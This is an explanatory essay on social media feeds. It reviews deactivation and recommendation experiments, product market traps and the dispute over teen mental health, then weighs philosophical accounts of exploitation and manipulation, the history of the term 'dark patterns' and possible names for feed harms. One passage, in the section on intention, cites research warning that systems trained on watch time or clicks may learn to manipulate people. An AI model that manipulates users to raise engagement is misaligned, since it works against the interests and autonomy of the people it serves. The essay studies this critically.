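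*Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep* (Agarwal and Ananthakrishnan, 2026) compared the phone use of nearly 7,000 Americans before and after they started using TikTok. Those who became heavy users added 221 minutes a week to their total screen time, or about half an hour a day, even though they spent less time on games and other social media. The increase was largest late at night, and heavy users went to bed later and slept somewhat less. Light users showed no effects.

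Following the same people over time is much better than comparing TikTok users with everyone else, but people choose when to install an app. Losing a job, for example, may lead someone both to start using TikTok and to stay up later. Whether someone counts as a heavy or light user also depends on what they did after joining, so the results can't be used to predict what would happen if a randomly chosen person installed the app.

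Most other research on short video relies on correlations. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) cites an analysis of 71 studies and 98,299 participants, in which people who watched more short videos tended to have worse attention (a correlation of −0.38) and weaker impulse control (−0.41). The first correlation means that differences in viewing can statistically account for about 14 per cent of the differences in attention. That is substantial for this kind of research, but people who find it hard to concentrate may prefer short videos.

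Sleep raises the same problem. The University of Kansas report *Students with lower self-control tend to procrastinate with short-form video* describes a survey in which students who used short videos to put off other things slept worse and felt more stressed. Some said they watched when they were already having trouble sleeping. The survey found no link with grades.

### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

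Randomly assigning people to leave a platform can show whether leaving changes how they feel. The largest experiment of this kind is *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The team recruited Americans who used one of the platforms for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid a randomly chosen 27 per cent of participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and paid the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

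| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in emotional state, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Where the improvement would move the median person | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |
| Improvement as a share of the average psychological intervention's | 22% | 15% |
| Change in daily use of the platform's app | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
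| Change in daily use of all apps | −9 minutes | No significant change |

The average effect on both platforms was equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The researchers also measured many political outcomes, which raises the risk of finding an effect by chance. The Facebook result remained statistically significant after a correction for this, but the Instagram result did not.

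The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) responded to alarmed posts about the study by pointing out that it found little evidence of harm. That fairly describes the average effect, but giving up an app costs less than therapy, so a benefit about a fifth as large as therapy's might still be worth having.

The average could hide a badly affected minority. An average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone who left Facebook improved by that much, or that 5 per cent improved by 1.2 while the rest felt no different. The researchers found no significant difference between heavier and lighter users, or between people who had started out in better and worse emotional states. This is some evidence that no vulnerable minority exists, but comparing two halves of a sample could easily miss a small group with members in both.

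The most striking subgroup result was for women aged 18 to 24, whose emotional state improved by 0.111 standard deviations when they left Instagram. Among people who left Facebook, those over 35 benefited more than younger ones. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, so both results need confirmation. The study included only adults, so it doesn't show how leaving would affect a 13-year-old.

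People with the most severe problems may not have taken part in the experiment. Less than 1 per cent of those invited completed it, and all of them had been willing to give up their accounts for $25 a week, which someone who found Facebook impossible to leave would presumably have refused to do.

Changes in app use also make the result hard to interpret. Participants who left Instagram spent just as much time on their phones as before because they moved to other apps, many of which have feeds of their own, so the experiment partly compared one feed with others. Leaving a platform also means losing friends' posts and local groups along with the recommendations, although participants could still use Messenger and WhatsApp. The result therefore combines the loss of one feed, the loss of everything else on the platform and the effects of whatever people did instead.

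### Turning off the recommendations

To isolate the feed's effect, researchers need to let people keep using the platform and change only how it selects videos. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), a research seminar abstract, describes an experiment that did this on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. For four weeks, the researchers paid some participants to turn off personalised recommendations and others to stop using Douyin.

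People who had turned off personalisation used Douyin less afterwards, felt more negatively about it and said they worked or studied more efficiently. People who had quit went back to using it about as much as before, and their mental health was worse than the control group's. Neither treatment changed cognitive ability. If these results hold up, quitting a platform can make people feel worse even when its recommendations encourage overuse, so experiments on quitting could miss a problem with the feed.

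A short abstract is limited evidence, though, and participants may have watched less simply because the videos were less interesting without personalisation. People use any product less when it gets worse. This doesn't explain the reported gain in efficiency as easily, but participants knew which treatment they had received and may have expected to get more done.

*A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, a trial that began in December 2024, makes a similar comparison. One group is asked to log out of their accounts, so that the algorithm no longer works for them, and another to give up the app. The trial also measures well-being and cognitive skills, and its registry entry lists it as ongoing. *The impact of algorithm and digital addiction on human capital accumulation* is another registered trial, with plans to recruit about 900 undergraduates and follow their grades, sleep and friendships.

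### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

People can also be stuck on a platform without lacking self-control. A student may dislike Instagram but keep using it because everyone else makes plans there. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) calls this a product market trap, in which people use something they would prefer didn't exist because being the only one without it is worse.

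Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested the idea with more than 1,000 American college students. To encourage honest answers, they told participants that their choices could lead to real payments and real deactivations. Their policy brief on the experiment, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives the main results.

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
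| Average payment they required to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they required when others on campus were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for all participants on campus to leave, including themselves | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would be better off if all left, judging by their choices | 60% | 46% |

The TikTok figures show how the trap works. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, a campus with it is worth −$24. Leaving while everyone else stays would cost that user another $55, for a total of −$79. Staying is therefore the sensible choice for each person, even though the average user would prefer that everyone left. An economist who looked only at the $55 would wrongly conclude that TikTok made its users better off.

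Non-users were even keener to see the platforms go, with 83 per cent willing to pay to remove TikTok from campus for four weeks and 56 per cent willing to pay to remove Instagram. Among users who wanted a platform gone, 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Fewer mentioned addiction. As a check, the researchers also asked about map apps, and only 5 per cent of participants wanted a world without them.

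Revealed preference therefore has a problem even when users have perfect self-control, because their choices depend on what everyone else has already chosen. This problem and limited self-control may also reinforce each other. Allcott and colleagues suggest in their brief that a person who overuses a platform makes it more attractive to friends, who then find it harder to stay away.

The evidence for a trap looks weaker for TikTok than the dollar figures suggest. Although 60 per cent of its users placed a negative value on having it on campus, only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps some of them wanted a month's break alongside everyone else on campus more than they wanted the app abolished. Among Instagram users, 57 per cent preferred a world without the app, but the average user would pay only $6 for a month without it on campus. College students also live unusually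 close to their friends, so the pressure to join in may be weaker for a 50-year-old. Like the deactivation study, the experiment concerned whole platforms, and a strictly chronological Instagram could trap people in the same way if all their friends were on it.

### The dispute over teenagers' mental health

American teenagers' mental health has worsened since about 2012, with more self-harm and more reports of depression. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, among others, blames smartphones and social media for much of the decline. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) responds to the main sceptical argument. Sceptics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers point out that experiments on quitting social media find small effects, and that social media use is only weakly correlated with poor mental health. If social media were the main cause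 of such a large decline, they argue, both the effects and the correlations should be much larger.

Between 2008 and 2022, a measure of psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations. In the deactivation study, the benefit of leaving Instagram for people of that age was about 17 per cent as large as that change.

Felton replies that these experiments measure what happens when people quit social media, whereas Haidt's claim is about what happens when teenagers join. A girl who has learned on Instagram to compare herself constantly with other people may go on doing so after she deletes her account. The experiments also last weeks, while teenagers use social media for years. A longer break might help more, although Felton acknowledges that the benefits might fade as people get used to being offline.

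The reply depends most on scale. In the experiments, one person leaves while nearly everyone they know stays. Haidt's claim is about a whole generation joining, which could change friendships and school life even for teenagers who have no account. Vaccine researchers face the same issue, because a person's risk of infection depends on how many others are vaccinated. The students wanted to be paid to leave by themselves but would pay for their whole campus to leave, which suggests that scale matters for social media too.

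This is a good answer to anyone who takes the small effects as proof that social media is harmless, but it doesn't show that social media caused the decline. Felton accepts that other causes, such as economic hardship, probably played a part. The argument also makes Haidt's claim harder to test, because researchers can't easily assign a generation to grow up without social media.

Facebook's spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005 came closer to such a test, because whole campuses gained access at different times. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health. This supports the view that social media can harm a community when most of its members join. But as Allcott and colleagues point out, Facebook had no news feed at the time, so a recommender system can't have caused the harm.

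Felton recommends experiments that randomly assign whole groups of people who know each other. For example, a trial could ask every student at some schools to give up social media and compare them with students at other schools. To isolate the effect of feeds, researchers would need a third set of schools where students kept their accounts but saw only posts from people they had chosen to follow.

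## When is capturing attention exploitation?

A company can wrong people without making them ill, so the small average benefit of quitting Facebook or Instagram doesn't settle whether feeds exploit their users. But trying to hold attention can't be wrong in itself. Peter Suderman, who writes for Reason, made this point in a discussion for American Compass, a conservative think tank. He said he wants readers to go on to his next sentence, just as Facebook wants people to stay with a new feature. The other guest, Matthew Crawford, had argued that technology firms go further than writers because they also collect data about people and use it to manipulate them.

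Suppose Nadia opens Instagram at ten in the evening to answer a friend who has had bad news. A recommended video catches her eye before she reaches her messages. At eleven she puts the phone down. She enjoyed some of the videos, wishes she had gone to bed and still hasn't replied. Meta has sold an hour's worth of advertising. Philosophers who think the company wronged her might say that it took unfair advantage of her, manipulated her or undermined her autonomy, and each charge depends on different facts about the evening.

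### Taking unfair advantage

The philosopher Allen Wood describes exploitation as using someone's weakness or vulnerability for one's own ends. That isn't always wrong. A basketball player exploits a defender's lapse of attention, and a lawyer exploits a hole in the other side's argument. For Wood, exploitation is wrong when it disrespects the person being exploited.

Nadia was vulnerable partly because she was tired and partly because she needed the app to get messages from her friends. A recovering gambler can stay out of casinos, but Nadia has to pass the feed to reach her messages.

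Meta also gained from the length of Nadia's visit, because a company that sells advertising in a feed earns more the longer she stays. A cigarette company earns the same from a packet that the buyer throws away, and a streaming service without advertising earns the same from a subscriber who watches nothing all month. Novelists are closer to the cigarette company, since they are paid when the reader buys the book and get nothing extra if the reader stays up until three.

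Disrespect is harder to establish. Critics point out that Nadia could get her messages and her friends' news without autoplay or an endless page, so the company can't excuse the lost hour as an unavoidable part of the service. They also object that whenever Nadia lingers on a video, she supplies data that help the company hold her attention for longer next time, whereas cigarettes don't adapt to each smoker. Critics find it demeaning to enlist people against themselves. A paternalist may insult Nadia by assuming that she doesn't know what is good for her, but at least the paternalist cares whether her life goes well.

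The argument about data is too broad by itself. A bookseller who remembers that a customer can't resist detective novels has the same sort of knowledge, and most customers would call that good service. The bookseller starts to look exploitative only by recommending another one after learning that the customer is spending the rent money on them. Whether Meta exploited Nadia therefore depends on whether the hour left her worse off, and on how the company responds to evidence that such hours often leave people worse off. If she was glad of the hour, Meta profited from her curiosity without exploiting her.

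### Influence behind a person's back

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They think the damage to people's autonomy is more serious than any financial loss.

The definition clearly fits one alleged practice. Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, discuss reports that Facebook could tell from teenagers' online behaviour when they felt low. Advertisers could then have reached them when they were worried about their looks or weight. Facebook denied doing this. If a company did, the teenagers would have had no idea why an advertisement appeared when it did.

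Nadia's evening is a less obvious case because much of the influence on her was in the open. A host who puts a cake in front of a guest on a diet is tempting the guest, not manipulating them, because the guest can see what is happening and decide how to respond. Uber's app has offered drivers their next job before they finish the current one. Drivers may feel pressed to carry on, but they understand what is going on, and so do people watching with autoplay.

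Nadia can't see how the system chose the videos. It may have learned that she watches for longer when she is tired, or that she rarely skips house renovations. She probably knows roughly that Meta chooses videos to keep her watching, and it is unclear how much more she would have to know before the influence stopped being covert. A notice at the top of the feed could end the secrecy, but Nadia would read it once and keep scrolling, so secrecy is not the whole problem.

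Nys and Engelen also warn against treating every influence that bypasses reasoning as manipulation. Yawning is contagious, for example, but people who yawn aren't manipulating those around them. People also make many respectable choices on hunches, including whom to marry, so a standard that condemned all unreasoned influence would rule out many ordinary choices. They argue that manipulation also requires an intention to steer someone towards the manipulator's own ends. They think commercial websites and apps often meet this condition, because companies design them to make money and present them as a personal service. Netflix, for example, labels a row of suggestions "because you watched".

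### Whether anyone has to intend the effect

Nobody at Meta planned Nadia's hour. The company may have wanted longer sessions in general, but software chose the videos, and the design was selected through experiments on millions of people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that a system trained on clicks, watch time or approval may learn to manipulate people to get them, even if its designers never intended it.

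Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, proposes defining manipulation by what a system is for and how it selects its means, rather than by anyone's intentions. Sean Parker, Facebook's founding president, has said that the company was "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology", but Klenk notes that we learn little even from this remark about how any particular user came to be influenced. On his definition, influence is manipulative if it serves a goal and the choice of method isn't explained by the aim of showing people reasons for what they do. YouTube's "watch next" system selects whatever is likely to keep someone watching, regardless of whether the person has a good reason to watch it.

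This view captures the indifference that many people dislike in feeds. But it may also count a novelist as manipulative for ending a chapter on a cliffhanger because it keeps people reading. If the novelist is cleared because a gripping story is itself a reason to read on, then an entertaining video is also a reason to keep watching, and the feed isn't manipulative either. Klenk acknowledges that the view needs a fuller account of what it takes to reveal reasons, and a way to avoid calling too many systems manipulative.

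A simpler approach is to accept that manipulation requires intention but deny that this excuses companies. Nys and Engelen argue that a company shows a worrying indifference to users' autonomy if it can foresee that its design will lead some of them to act against their own wishes and carries on. If it seeks out the users most likely to give in, the wrong is deliberate. The law and ordinary morality treat physical dangers in much the same way. A landlord who ignores a rotten staircase doesn't intend anyone to fall, but can hardly plead ignorance after the first fall. Meta's intentions affect how harshly we should judge it more than whether it is at fault.

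### Desires a person would rather not act on

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, asks what feeds do to people's ability to be themselves. He starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which people find themselves with, and second-order desires, which concern the desires they want to have. Nadia, for example, wants to watch the next video but would rather not want to. When people act on desires they endorse, their will is in alignment, which Brown treats as one part of authenticity. The standard example of someone whose will is out of alignment is an addict who wants to quit and can't.

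Brown argues that feeds produce this conflict by design, because they learn mainly from behaviour, and behaviour is a poor guide to second-order desires. Someone who stops on a video for twelve seconds may like such videos, may think them a waste of time but find this one eye-catching, or may be watching out of hatred. They may not be watching, because their spouse has started talking to them. The system records the same twelve seconds in each case. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar objection to revealed preference in the 1970s. Someone who sees a smoker light up can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another packet.

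The objection shows that a feed can fail to account for second-order desires, but not that it systematically works against them. A feed that ignored them would still satisfy some by chance. Showing that feeds favour the desires people reject requires evidence that those desires produce more engagement, which is why the experiments on self-control matter so much here. Brown relies on the phone-use experiment by Allcott and colleagues.

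Second-order desires may also not deserve so much authority. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and deep down wants to paint. But someone else might want to be the kind of person who reads philosophy in the evenings only because their parents would approve, in which case their desire to watch cat videos may be the authentic one.

Nys and Engelen think autonomy is more robust than this. A person's values usually leave room for many choices, so a shop can steer vegetarians towards one brand of tofu without violating their autonomy, but not towards a hamburger. If Netflix tempts someone into watching a whole series, Nys and Engelen find it "a rather poor excuse" to say that the person didn't really want to. They also cite the example of a man who rejects his urge to shoplift but keeps giving in to it. The urge is so much part of his character that it may still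 express who he is.

A single hour of scrolling may well be something Nadia accepts about herself. The shoplifting example is less convincing as a defence of feeds, because by the same reasoning a company could cultivate her taste for scrolling and then cite that taste as proof that it had respected her. Nys and Engelen themselves accept that small changes can add up, as when recommendations gradually draw someone into conspiracy theories they would once have rejected.

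### What people can learn from their recommendations

Behavioural data can also reveal something that people haven't admitted to themselves. Brown describes how Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". Brown thinks recommendations can help people understand themselves, as friends and relatives often do, partly because people's online behaviour includes things they don't tell their friends.

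The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to people relying on algorithms to learn what is in their own minds. If a health band detected anger in someone's voice, it would be odd for them to announce on that basis that they were angry. Brown replies that House didn't defer to Netflix in this way. The recommendations prompted her to ask a question, and she answered it herself.

The greater danger is that people misread why they see something. In another of Brown's examples, Farah, a progressive Muslim from a conservative family, notices that her feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must still behave like a conservative, and withdraws from her relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts because of the part of London she lives in. A label saying that "users like you" enjoyed these posts wouldn't help her unless it specified whether "like you" referred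 to her behaviour or her neighbourhood.

These benefits complicate the obvious remedy of letting people choose everything for themselves. House would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist. Brown suggests that a system could instead tell users which group they resemble and ask whether they want more of what that group likes. This would preserve the surprise and let users refuse it. House's story also didn't require an endless page, since a person can learn a lot from one unexpected playlist.

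### Attention owed to other people

Nadia's friend, who is still waiting for a reply, has also lost something. In *Simone Weil, the attention economy, and the annihilation of autonomy*, Lawson draws on Weil, a French philosopher who thought that ethics depends on truly attending to other people. Lawson argues that feeds replace this attention with a hollow substitute and calls the result a form of violence.

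On a more modest version, paying attention well is a moral skill. A babysitter who stares at a phone all evening has been negligent even if the child sleeps soundly. Good friends notice when something is wrong, and they get better at noticing through practice. If software decides what people notice, they may lose the skill, much as someone who always drives an automatic car forgets how to change gear. They might lose it even if the software chose well, for example by reminding Nadia to write to her friend.

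This explains why an hour can matter more than its length suggests, but it doesn't distinguish feeds from other absorbing things. Someone engrossed in a novel also neglects messages. There is little good evidence that feeds damage the skill itself. Researchers have found that people who often use several media at once are more easily distracted, but distractible people may be more inclined to do so in the first place. Feeds can also direct attention to people who need it, such as the victims of a distant flood whom Nadia would not otherwise have heard of.

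### The liberal reply

Liberals answer that Nadia is an adult and may spend her evenings as she likes. People regret second helpings and staying late at parties without concluding that the host exploited them. Many participants in the experiment on phone use wanted no change. An essay from the Prindle Institute cites Alexis de Tocqueville's warning against putting the state in charge of people's interests, and argues that compulsive use is a symptom of a deeper difficulty in relating to others and finding a place in the world. If so, limiting the app would not solve Nadia's underlying problem.

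The reply also has a commercial version, which Nys and Engelen illustrate with Adam Smith's butcher, brewer and baker. Buyers and sellers benefit each other by pursuing their own interests, and anyone who dislikes the bargain can walk away. But the baker's customers see the price before they buy. On ad-funded sites, as *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?* explains, people give their attention in exchange for media as they consume them. Nadia therefore learns how much attention she has given only at eleven o'clock, after she has given it.

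Now suppose she has tried to cut down. In January she set a limit of 30 minutes a day and dismissed it most nights. In March she deleted the app, then reinstalled it a week later because her friends make their plans there. The advice to respect her choice is no longer clear, because her choices conflict.

Participants in the same experiment were, on average, willing to pay to keep their limits, which suggests that they wanted them. Nadia's failed attempt to stop doesn't prove on its own that she wants to stop, because a sceptic might say that her nightly choice shows what she really wants. Plenty of people pay for a gym and stay at home, perhaps because they like the idea of exercise more than exercise itself.

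Helping Nadia keep a limit she has chosen isn't paternalism, because nobody is putting their own judgement in place of hers. She should still be able to change her mind, and a limit that takes a day to lift would allow this. She could decide on Tuesday to watch more on Wednesday, but she couldn't decide at half past ten to watch until midnight. A compulsory cap is different because it would also bind people who are happy with their use, and they have a real complaint.

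The liberal reply therefore still holds as an objection to telling adults how long they may scroll, but it is a much weaker defence of a company that makes limits hard to find and easy to dismiss. Its strength against rules about design is somewhere in between, because a ban on autoplay would restrain the company but also annoy users who like the feature. Letting users turn autoplay back on would meet most of that objection. The reply is weaker for children, because liberals generally accept that adults may protect children from their own choices.

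### Dividing the responsibility

The political scientist José Marichal told Hendrix (2026), in *How to Become an Algorithmic Problem*, that "we're choosing part of this". He describes an implicit "algorithmic contract" in which people give up some novelty and unpredictability, and in return companies relieve their boredom and spare them from sorting through a flood of information. The comparison with a social contract is imperfect, as he admits, partly because people can't easily consent to terms they don't know. Netflix sorts its users into roughly 2,000 clusters to recommend films, and Marichal says he doesn't know who else is in his cluster or what the criteria are.

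Other philosophers think users have duties too. Aylsworth and Castro (2022), in *On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist*, discuss a duty users have to themselves to use technology deliberately, so that it doesn't conflict with their goals, and argue that they have a matching duty to others. On this view, Nadia owes it to herself to put the phone down, and perhaps to her friends not to make Instagram the only way to reach her.

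*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) studies people who take such responsibility by ignoring some recommendations to protect their preferences. It draws on the psychological theory that people drift back to their original opinions after a temporary change, so consuming less recommended content should help them recover. This may work well for someone who worries that a feed is changing their politics, but it is less useful to Nadia, who has trouble ignoring recommendations.

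Giving Nadia more responsibility doesn't leave Meta with less. A burglar is no less guilty because the householder carelessly left the door unlocked. Comparing what Nadia and Meta each know and can change is more useful. Nadia knows how she feels at eleven o'clock and can change her own evening. Meta can change millions of evenings with one setting, and only Meta can run experiments on its feed to find out which settings people regret.

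Meta can't know whether Nadia regrets a particular hour, but it can see her failed attempts to cut down. She set a limit in its app, dismissed it night after night, deleted the app and came back. Meta could respond by offering her a limit that is harder to dismiss. Ignoring the pattern would be negligent once Meta knew from its own research what the pattern usually means. If Meta used the pattern to send notifications when they were most likely to bring her back, it would be exploiting her in Wood's sense, even if no employee had ever heard of her.

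## What would naming the harm achieve?

Suppose Nadia complains to a consumer-protection office about her evening on Instagram. She lost no money, nobody lied to her and the app worked as it should, so the office may not know what to do with her letter. A doctor won't find her problem in the diagnostic manuals. Nadia can explain what happened, but she has no word for it that an official would recognise. Critics of feeds think a name would help people like her understand what is happening to them and get something done about it.

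### Wrongs that nobody has named

The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the best-known account of how a missing concept can harm people. She calls the harm hermeneutical injustice, from the Greek word for interpreting. People suffer it when they can't make sense of an important experience, or can't get others to understand it, because their society lacks the concept they need. The gap is unjust if it exists because people like them haven't had a fair chance to shape shared ideas, a disadvantage Fricker calls hermeneutical marginalisation.

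Her main example is Carmita Wood, who worked in the nuclear physics department at Cornell University in the 1970s. *Hermeneutical Injustice* (Falbo, 2022) reports that Wood's boss persistently made sexual advances and would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers. She quit and applied for unemployment insurance. When asked why she had left, she gave "personal reasons", and the authorities turned down her claim.

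Wood then went to Lin Farley, who directed the university's Women's Section. Farley had been teaching a course on women and work, and had found that every woman in her class had left or lost a job because of how men behaved towards her. The women concluded that these were all cases of the same thing, which they came to call sexual harassment. In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, Milano and Prunkl stress that the name came from people comparing their experiences, which they could do because the university gave them somewhere to talk.

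The name let Wood treat her private embarrassment as something her boss had done, and gave her a reason for leaving her job that an unemployment insurance office could learn to accept. The lack of a concept had not hurt her boss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* compares such gaps to a public health service that covers nobody's dental care, which harms only the people who can't afford a dentist.

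Some cases are less severe than Wood's. Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice and The Preservation of Ignorance* (2016), treats Wood as a maximal case because she could not fully make sense of the experience even to herself. Some philosophers doubt this, since Wood had the insight to seek help from a feminist discussion group, but few dispute that she couldn't make the insurance office understand. Joe, the hero of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, is at the other extreme. He is educated and middle-class, knows exactly that a religious fanatic is stalking him, and could explain this to almost anyone except the police, because their form has no box for it. Some communities fall between these extremes because they have good words for an experience but can't get outsiders to use them.

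### Are feeds a case of this?

Nadia's position is closer to Joe's than to the maximal case. She and almost everyone she knows understand what happened, but no institution has a category for it. She can tell a friend that she lost an hour to Instagram, and the friend will know what she means. Teenagers complain about their algorithms, and newspapers have been warning about social media for years.

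It is also doubtful that the missing box is an injustice in Fricker's sense. Adults who use Instagram include journalists, judges and members of parliament, who have more influence over public language than almost anyone. The case for calling it an injustice is better for children, who use feeds heavily but can't vote, and depend on adults to write both the laws and the news. For adults, the gap may just be an ordinary failure of institutions to keep up with technology, though it could still be worth fixing.

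Milano and Prunkl give a different reason to think that feeds prevent people from understanding them. Farley's students could compare experiences because they sat in the same room. People watch YouTube's recommendations alone and can't see what the system recommends to others. This isolation, which Milano and Prunkl call epistemic fragmentation, can make it harder for people to form a new concept, get others to adopt it, and realise that it applies to them. For example, a woman who sees advertisements only for badly paid jobs on a website can't tell whether men see the same ones. Researchers, rather than the women affected, discovered that Google's advertising system showed fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs to users listed as female.

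This argument applies to some complaints about feeds much better than to others. People who scroll until one in the morning know that they have done it, and many of them discuss it with each other, often on the same apps. Milano and Prunkl themselves accept that the internet has made it easier for isolated people to find others like them. But users could not learn by talking to each other that an update had added twelve seconds a day to everyone's use, or that an app sends more notifications to people who have tried to quit. Outsiders need the company's data to discover such things, and a new word would not give them access to it.

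People can also know a concept and still get little help from it. Milano and Prunkl discuss girls who know that photographs on Instagram are posed and filtered, often because they have talked about it at school, but still feel inadequate. Similarly, a tired person may know several words for the harm and keep scrolling.

Falbo adds that people sometimes already have an accurate concept, but another idea stops them from applying it. When Brock Turner, a student athlete at Stanford, raped an unconscious woman, everyone involved knew what rape was. But many people picture rapists as deviants and strangers, and Turner fitted the image of a "golden boy" instead. With feeds, the idea that interferes is probably weak willpower. People who believe they are lazy already have an explanation for their lost evenings and no reason to look for another. A better name for the harm would have to displace that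 explanation, and a bad one could itself stop people from recognising the harm.

### How "dark patterns" became law

The term "dark patterns" shows that a name coined on a blog can end up in legislation. Harry Brignull, a designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, introduced it in July 2010. Designers already used "antipattern" for bad design that resulted from laziness or error. In *Dark Patterns*, Brignull (2010) wanted a word for designs carefully crafted to trick people, for instance into buying insurance they didn't want. Later that month he registered darkpatterns.org with "the specific goal of naming and shaming deceptive user interfaces" (quoted in Wikipedia, *Dark pattern*). The name implied that the designer was to blame, and the site gave examples that anyone could check.

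Brignull compiled his list from personal observation, without a documented method, according to *Integrating Dark Pattern Taxonomies* (2024). Other researchers were more systematic. Conti and Sobiesk, whose study appeared the same year as his list, had 22 undergraduates collect examples for a year and combined them with suggestions from about 75 people at a hackers' conference. In *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur and colleagues searched some 11,000 shopping websites for such designs and sorted what they found into 15 types. Researchers kept adding labels, and a later project reduced more than 200 of them to 64 types, according to *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise* (2025).

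Lawyers took up the name "dark patterns" more readily than the research. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024) reviewed legal writing and found that lawyers cited Brignull's original definition more than any other. Half of the papers did not engage with the researchers' classifications at all, and only 14 per cent focused on them. A catchy phrase with a few clear examples seems to have been enough to interest lawyers.

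Legislators and regulators then took up the term "dark pattern". Under the privacy law that Californians approved in 2020, agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent. In *Legal phrase* (April 2022), O'Toole told fellow word researchers on a mailing list that the designers' jargon was becoming a legally defined term. India issued guidelines in 2023, and *Dark Patterns in Indian Quick Commerce Apps* (2026) matches academic labels such as "forced enrollment" and "hidden costs" to the practices the guidelines prohibit. In November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would prohibit dark patterns across the European Union. Two days earlier, Euronews' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had reported that the Commission planned to ban ten manipulative designs.

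Brignull's site, Deceptive Patterns, now encourages people arguing against a deceptive design to cite the penalties other companies have faced, calling this "a much more powerful way to talk to business owners". This suggests that the name became more effective once it had law behind it. The site has also replaced "dark" with "deceptive", on the advice of the World Wide Web Foundation, but many researchers and regulators still use the old term. Anyone who coins a name for the harm done by feeds will probably have as little control over how others use it.

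It is hard to say how much credit the term "dark patterns" deserves. Consumer law prohibited misleading practices long before 2010, and legislators might have acted against hidden charges without the term. Its success is also weak evidence that other new terms will succeed, because the ones that failed have been forgotten. Still, the term made it natural to treat a pre-ticked insurance box and a subscription that is nearly impossible to cancel as examples of the same problem, when each might otherwise have looked like one company's dishonest practice.

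Feeds are harder to deal with in this way. A dark pattern usually interferes with one identifiable choice, and the customer either meant to buy the insurance or didn't. An hour of scrolling consists of hundreds of tiny decisions to continue, and Nadia might defend any one of them. The Commission's proposal reflects this difference. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal prohibits dark patterns but has separate provisions to regulate addictive design features.

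### Six candidate names

Several names are already in use besides "algorithmic complacency" and "attention casino". The European proposals use "addictive design", and a 2024 New York law on children's use of social media uses "addictive feed". "Doomscrolling", a term that spread during the pandemic, means compulsively scrolling through bad news. "Limbic capitalism" is the historian David Courtwright's term for industries that profit by encouraging excessive consumption, after the limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion and reward.

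| Name | Who seems to be at fault | Mechanism it implies | Can researchers measure it? | Could a court apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic complacency | The user | People stop choosing for themselves | Partly, by comparing what people accept with what they would pick | No, because it describes no conduct by a company |
| Attention casino | The operator | Unpredictable rewards and absorption, as in machine gambling | Only one feature at a time | Not as a test, though lawyers can use it to persuade |
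| Addictive design | The designer | Particular features cause compulsive or excessive use | Yes, by removing a feature and observing what people do | Yes, if the law defines "excessive" |
| Addictive feed | The company that ranks the posts | Personalised selection keeps people scrolling | Personalisation is easy to check, addiction is not | Yes, if the test is personalisation |
| Doomscrolling | Mostly the user | Anxiety makes people look for more bad news | Yes, with questionnaires | No |
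| Limbic capitalism | A whole economic system | Industries target the brain's responses to pleasure | Hardly | No |

Calling users complacent suggests that the remedy is for them to be more attentive, which a company could readily accept, whereas calling a feed a casino implies that somebody owns it, sets the odds and takes the profits. Morris (2026), in *Social Media Health Warnings*, complains that people talk about social media "like it's weather", as though it had just happened to them, and that this suits the platforms. He welcomes the courtroom phrase "digital casino", but objects that casinos at least have an exit.

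The casino names have a different weakness, which is that they imply unpredictable rewards keep people scrolling, and nobody has directly shown this. A company facing this accusation could spend the trial explaining how its product differs from a slot machine, when the important issue is whether people use the product for longer than they want to.

Holden prefers "attention casino" to "attention economy", partly because "economy" suggests an orderly relation between cause and effect. The main advantage of "casino" is that it implies a particular operator, but Holden loses this by applying the phrase so widely. "Limbic capitalism" has the same problem from the start, because it names an economic system and nobody can sue one, even if Courtwright is right that tobacco, junk food and apps have a common history.

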